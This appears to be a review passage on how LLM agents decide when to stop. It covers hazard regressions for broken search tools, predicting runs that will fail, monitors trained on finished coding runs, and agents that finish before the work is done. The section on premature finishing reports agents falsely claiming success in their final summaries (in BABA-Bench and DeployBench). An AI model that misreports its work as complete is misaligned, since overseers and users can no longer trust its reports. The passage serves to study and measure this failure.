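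If an agent's search tool has broken, the agent should become more likely to stop searching with each useless result. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this on factual questions that each required two pieces of evidence. The agent could search a collection of ten paragraphs and had eight actions, including its final answer. The researchers made the tool return irrelevant paragraphs throughout, only at the beginning, or from the third result onwards. After each result, they asked a copy of the agent whether it was useful or useless, then discarded the copy so the question couldn't influence the run.

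The models judged a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but they rarely acted on this. After five such judgements in a row, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of actions. Stopping to answer would have produced more correct answers. When forced to answer at that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions, although it had answered only one of them when left alone.

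These counts show that the hazard is low, but not whether it responds to evidence. When a tool is broken from the start, the number of useless results equals the number of steps, so an agent that only counts steps looks as if it were weighing evidence. Zhang and colleagues showed this with simulated agents by comparing the hazard after four or five failed results with the hazard after one or two. An agent that always stopped at its sixth action scored +0.50, and one that stopped after five useless judgements scored +0.44.

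Their regression separates the two by using runs in which the tool sometimes worked. It covers decisions made just after a result that the agent had judged useless:

P(answer) = step effect + failure-pattern effect + β × run + γ × earlier.

Here "run" is the current number of consecutive results the agent has judged useless, and "earlier" is 1 if the agent judged any previous result useful and 0 otherwise. The model is linear, not logistic, so β and γ are changes in probability.

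Suppose three agents have each seen five results under the same failure pattern. The first judged all five useless, the second found only result 1 useful, and the third found only result 3 useful. Their values of "run" are 5, 4 and 2. The step effect is the same for all three, so the second and third agents differ by 2β, which gives β. The first and second differ by β − γ, so γ follows once β is known. All the information about β therefore comes from runs with an earlier useful result, which supplied between 5% and 31% of the decisions. The calculation assumes that each further useless result has the same effect.

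The table gives the estimates in percentage points. In the last row, after five consecutive useless judgements, the software removed every action except answering.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier useful result (γ), unaided | +8 | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| Each further useless result (β), unaided | −1 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| β, prompt states the number of actions | −3 | −3 | −4 | +4 |
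| β, prompt states the five-result rule | −9 | +4 | −3 | +7 |
| β, software enforces the rule | +17 | +15 | +15 | +14 |

The enforced rule shows the value of β when stopping follows the evidence. None of the unaided models comes close to that value, and for the three smaller ones β can't be distinguished from zero. Stating the rule in words helped only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, and only partly. Qwen3-32B's apparent response to evidence when it was told its number of actions (+4) did not replicate on 300 fresh questions, where the estimate was zero.

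Telling the smaller models their action limit caused them to answer at the deadline. With a broken tool, doubling the stated limit from 8 actions to 16 moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth, with no gain in success. Under the enforced rule, the timing of their answers didn't change. Success rates alone wouldn't have revealed this difference, since Qwen3-8B, averaged over all the failure patterns, was right 46.4% of the time with the limit stated and 47.4% with the rule enforced.

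Most of this evidence comes from fairly small models. Claude Sonnet 5, tested on 100 questions, was the only unaided model whose stopping partly followed the evidence. It still used up its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule would have made it answer.

### Abandoning runs that will fail

An agent can also stop because it predicts that it won't succeed. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models and then replayed them. After each step, they asked the same model how much more of its budget the task would need, or whether success had become impossible. They calculated what would have happened if each run had ended at the first "impossible" answer.

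This policy would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't account for the tokens used to ask the question at every step. The savings could have been larger if the models had detected failure earlier. In failed runs, they still answered that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

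The averages combine four very different tasks. About 97% of the false alarms came from Warehouse, a simulated supply business in which the researchers set cash targets and spending limits after the run so that half of the runs would count as feasible. On the coding task, the policy saved 7% to 51% of the tokens on failed runs, with no false alarms in 512 estimates per model. On a short search task, it saved almost no tokens for most models.

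The false-alarm rates also understate the problem, because they are calculated per estimate and one false alarm is enough to end a run. GPT-5.2's rate of 13.8% on Warehouse, from 176 false alarms, was the highest apart from Qwen3-235B's. Each run had ten estimates, so the false alarms must have occurred in at least 18 of the 64 feasible runs, or 28%.

Small chances of wrongly stopping a run add up over repeated checks, just as small stopping probabilities add up over tokens. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a target for the share of successful runs that survive all checks, and divides the allowed losses among the early steps. For 90% of successful runs to survive five equally strict, independent checks, each check would have to pass about 98% of them. At a 90% target, the paper's method saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single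 check.

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) monitors an agent with a small separate model trained on finished coding runs. The model reads the agent's last three actions and their results, then predicts whether the run will eventually fail. It is therefore not designed to stop an expensive run that would succeed. *StopLoss* uses the highest failure score from each successful run to set the alarm threshold.

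The monitor's threshold was set to lose at most 5% of successful runs, but that limit did not hold on every benchmark. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the monitor lost 1% of successful runs, stopped 5% of failing runs and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, with the same agent, it stopped half of the failing runs and lowered the cost per solved task by 24%, but it lost 28% of the successful runs. Total spending on SWE-bench Pro fell by about 45%, which is worthwhile only if solving fewer tasks is acceptable.

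Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate judge in the study, but using it to monitor Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified raised the cost per solved task by 35% because the checks cost more than the early stops saved.

### Finishing before the work is done

The opposite mistake is a premature stop, which *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists separately from carrying on after the final answer.

Current agents often finish prematurely. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases based on the work of patient advocates, who deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers on a patient's behalf. Of 1,974 runs, 1,053 didn't achieve every required outcome. The agent itself called the "finish" action in 744 of these (71%), while 219 reached the 150-action limit. Only 3% of the early finishes came before the agent had carried out any operation.

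Many of these agents wrongly reported success. Of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% came from incomplete runs. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents had to get published research software running, the agent ended 102 of 181 failed runs itself and reported success in 60 of them. Some agents had run a real check before finishing, but it tested the wrong thing or was weaker than the official one, so their stopping responded to poor evidence.

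Agents sometimes seem to treat the end of a message as the end of the task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was supposed to carry out a research project. The agent wrote a hypothesis but ran no experiments. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it announced that it was stopping and added "Ready for your next instruction." Pausing there would be normal in a chat, but nobody was waiting to reply in this run.

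An early finish doesn't prove that more steps would have helped. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that achieved every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 30% to 92% for one and from 44% to 97% for the other. Many early finishes may therefore have come from agents that didn't know what to do next. Testing whether more steps would help requires blocking the "finish" action and measuring how often the agent then completes the case, as researchers have done with single responses.

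Requiring agents to support a stop with evidence can reduce these errors. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) compared this approach with an ordinary controller, starting agents from incomplete checkpoints. The ordinary controller allowed an unsupported early stop in 40 of 66 runs, and the evidence method allowed none. The study covered only 22 tasks and reports that the improvement involves a trade-off.

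### What the regression adds to average run length

Average run length is a poor measure of how well an agent stops. In Vasudevan and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 averaged 67, 69 and 71 steps per case, but achieved all the required outcomes in 29%, 54% and 82% of runs, respectively. The timing of individual answers can also mislead. When told its number of actions, Qwen3-32B answered questions with a broken tool at around the sixth action, as it did under the enforced rule. Only a comparison of runs at the same step but with different evidence showed that its decision to answer depended mostly on the step count.

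A hazard regression makes that comparison, but differences between tasks can distort it. Suppose an agent's chance of answering rises from 30% after one useless result to 40% after three on easy questions, and from 5% to 15% on hard ones. If 80% of the decisions after one useless result concern easy questions, but only 20% of those after three do, the pooled chance falls from 25% to 20%. The pooled regression then shows the agent becoming less likely to answer as useless results accumulate, even though it correctly becomes more likely to answer on both kinds of question. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues also compared runs on the same question under different failure patterns. The unaided estimates stayed between 0 and −3 points per useless result.

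An agent that knows its step limit may plan around it, as the smaller models did when their deadline moved. In that case, a hazard measured under one limit doesn't predict the hazard under another. Logs can also mix decisions to stop with runs cut off by the limit. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) includes runs that reached the maximum of 30 steps in its "Early Stop" category. Counting these runs as decisions to stop makes the hazard rise suddenly at step 30, where the software ended them.

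The hardest problem is that an agent's own actions produce much of the evidence in the regression. Poor queries bring back useless results, so a long run of useless results may be a sign of an agent that searches badly and may also be bad at stopping. The runs still going are also a selected group. If an agent answers as soon as it finds something good enough, the runs that continue after a useful result are the ones in which that result wasn't enough. This pushes γ down. Bogdanov and colleagues observed this kind of selection. Although claims can only accumulate, the average share of other agents that the remaining agents had seen claim sometimes fell over time, because agents that had seen many claims were more likely to claim and leave.

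Choosing at random when the tool breaks helps but doesn't remove the selection. The groups are alike at the start, but by the fifth step different kinds of runs may have left each group, as with the patients in Bartlett and colleagues' imagined trial. A cleaner test would copy a run at a given step, give one copy a useful result and the other a useless one, and compare the next decision. Both copies would have the same history and still be running, so any difference in stopping would come from the result.
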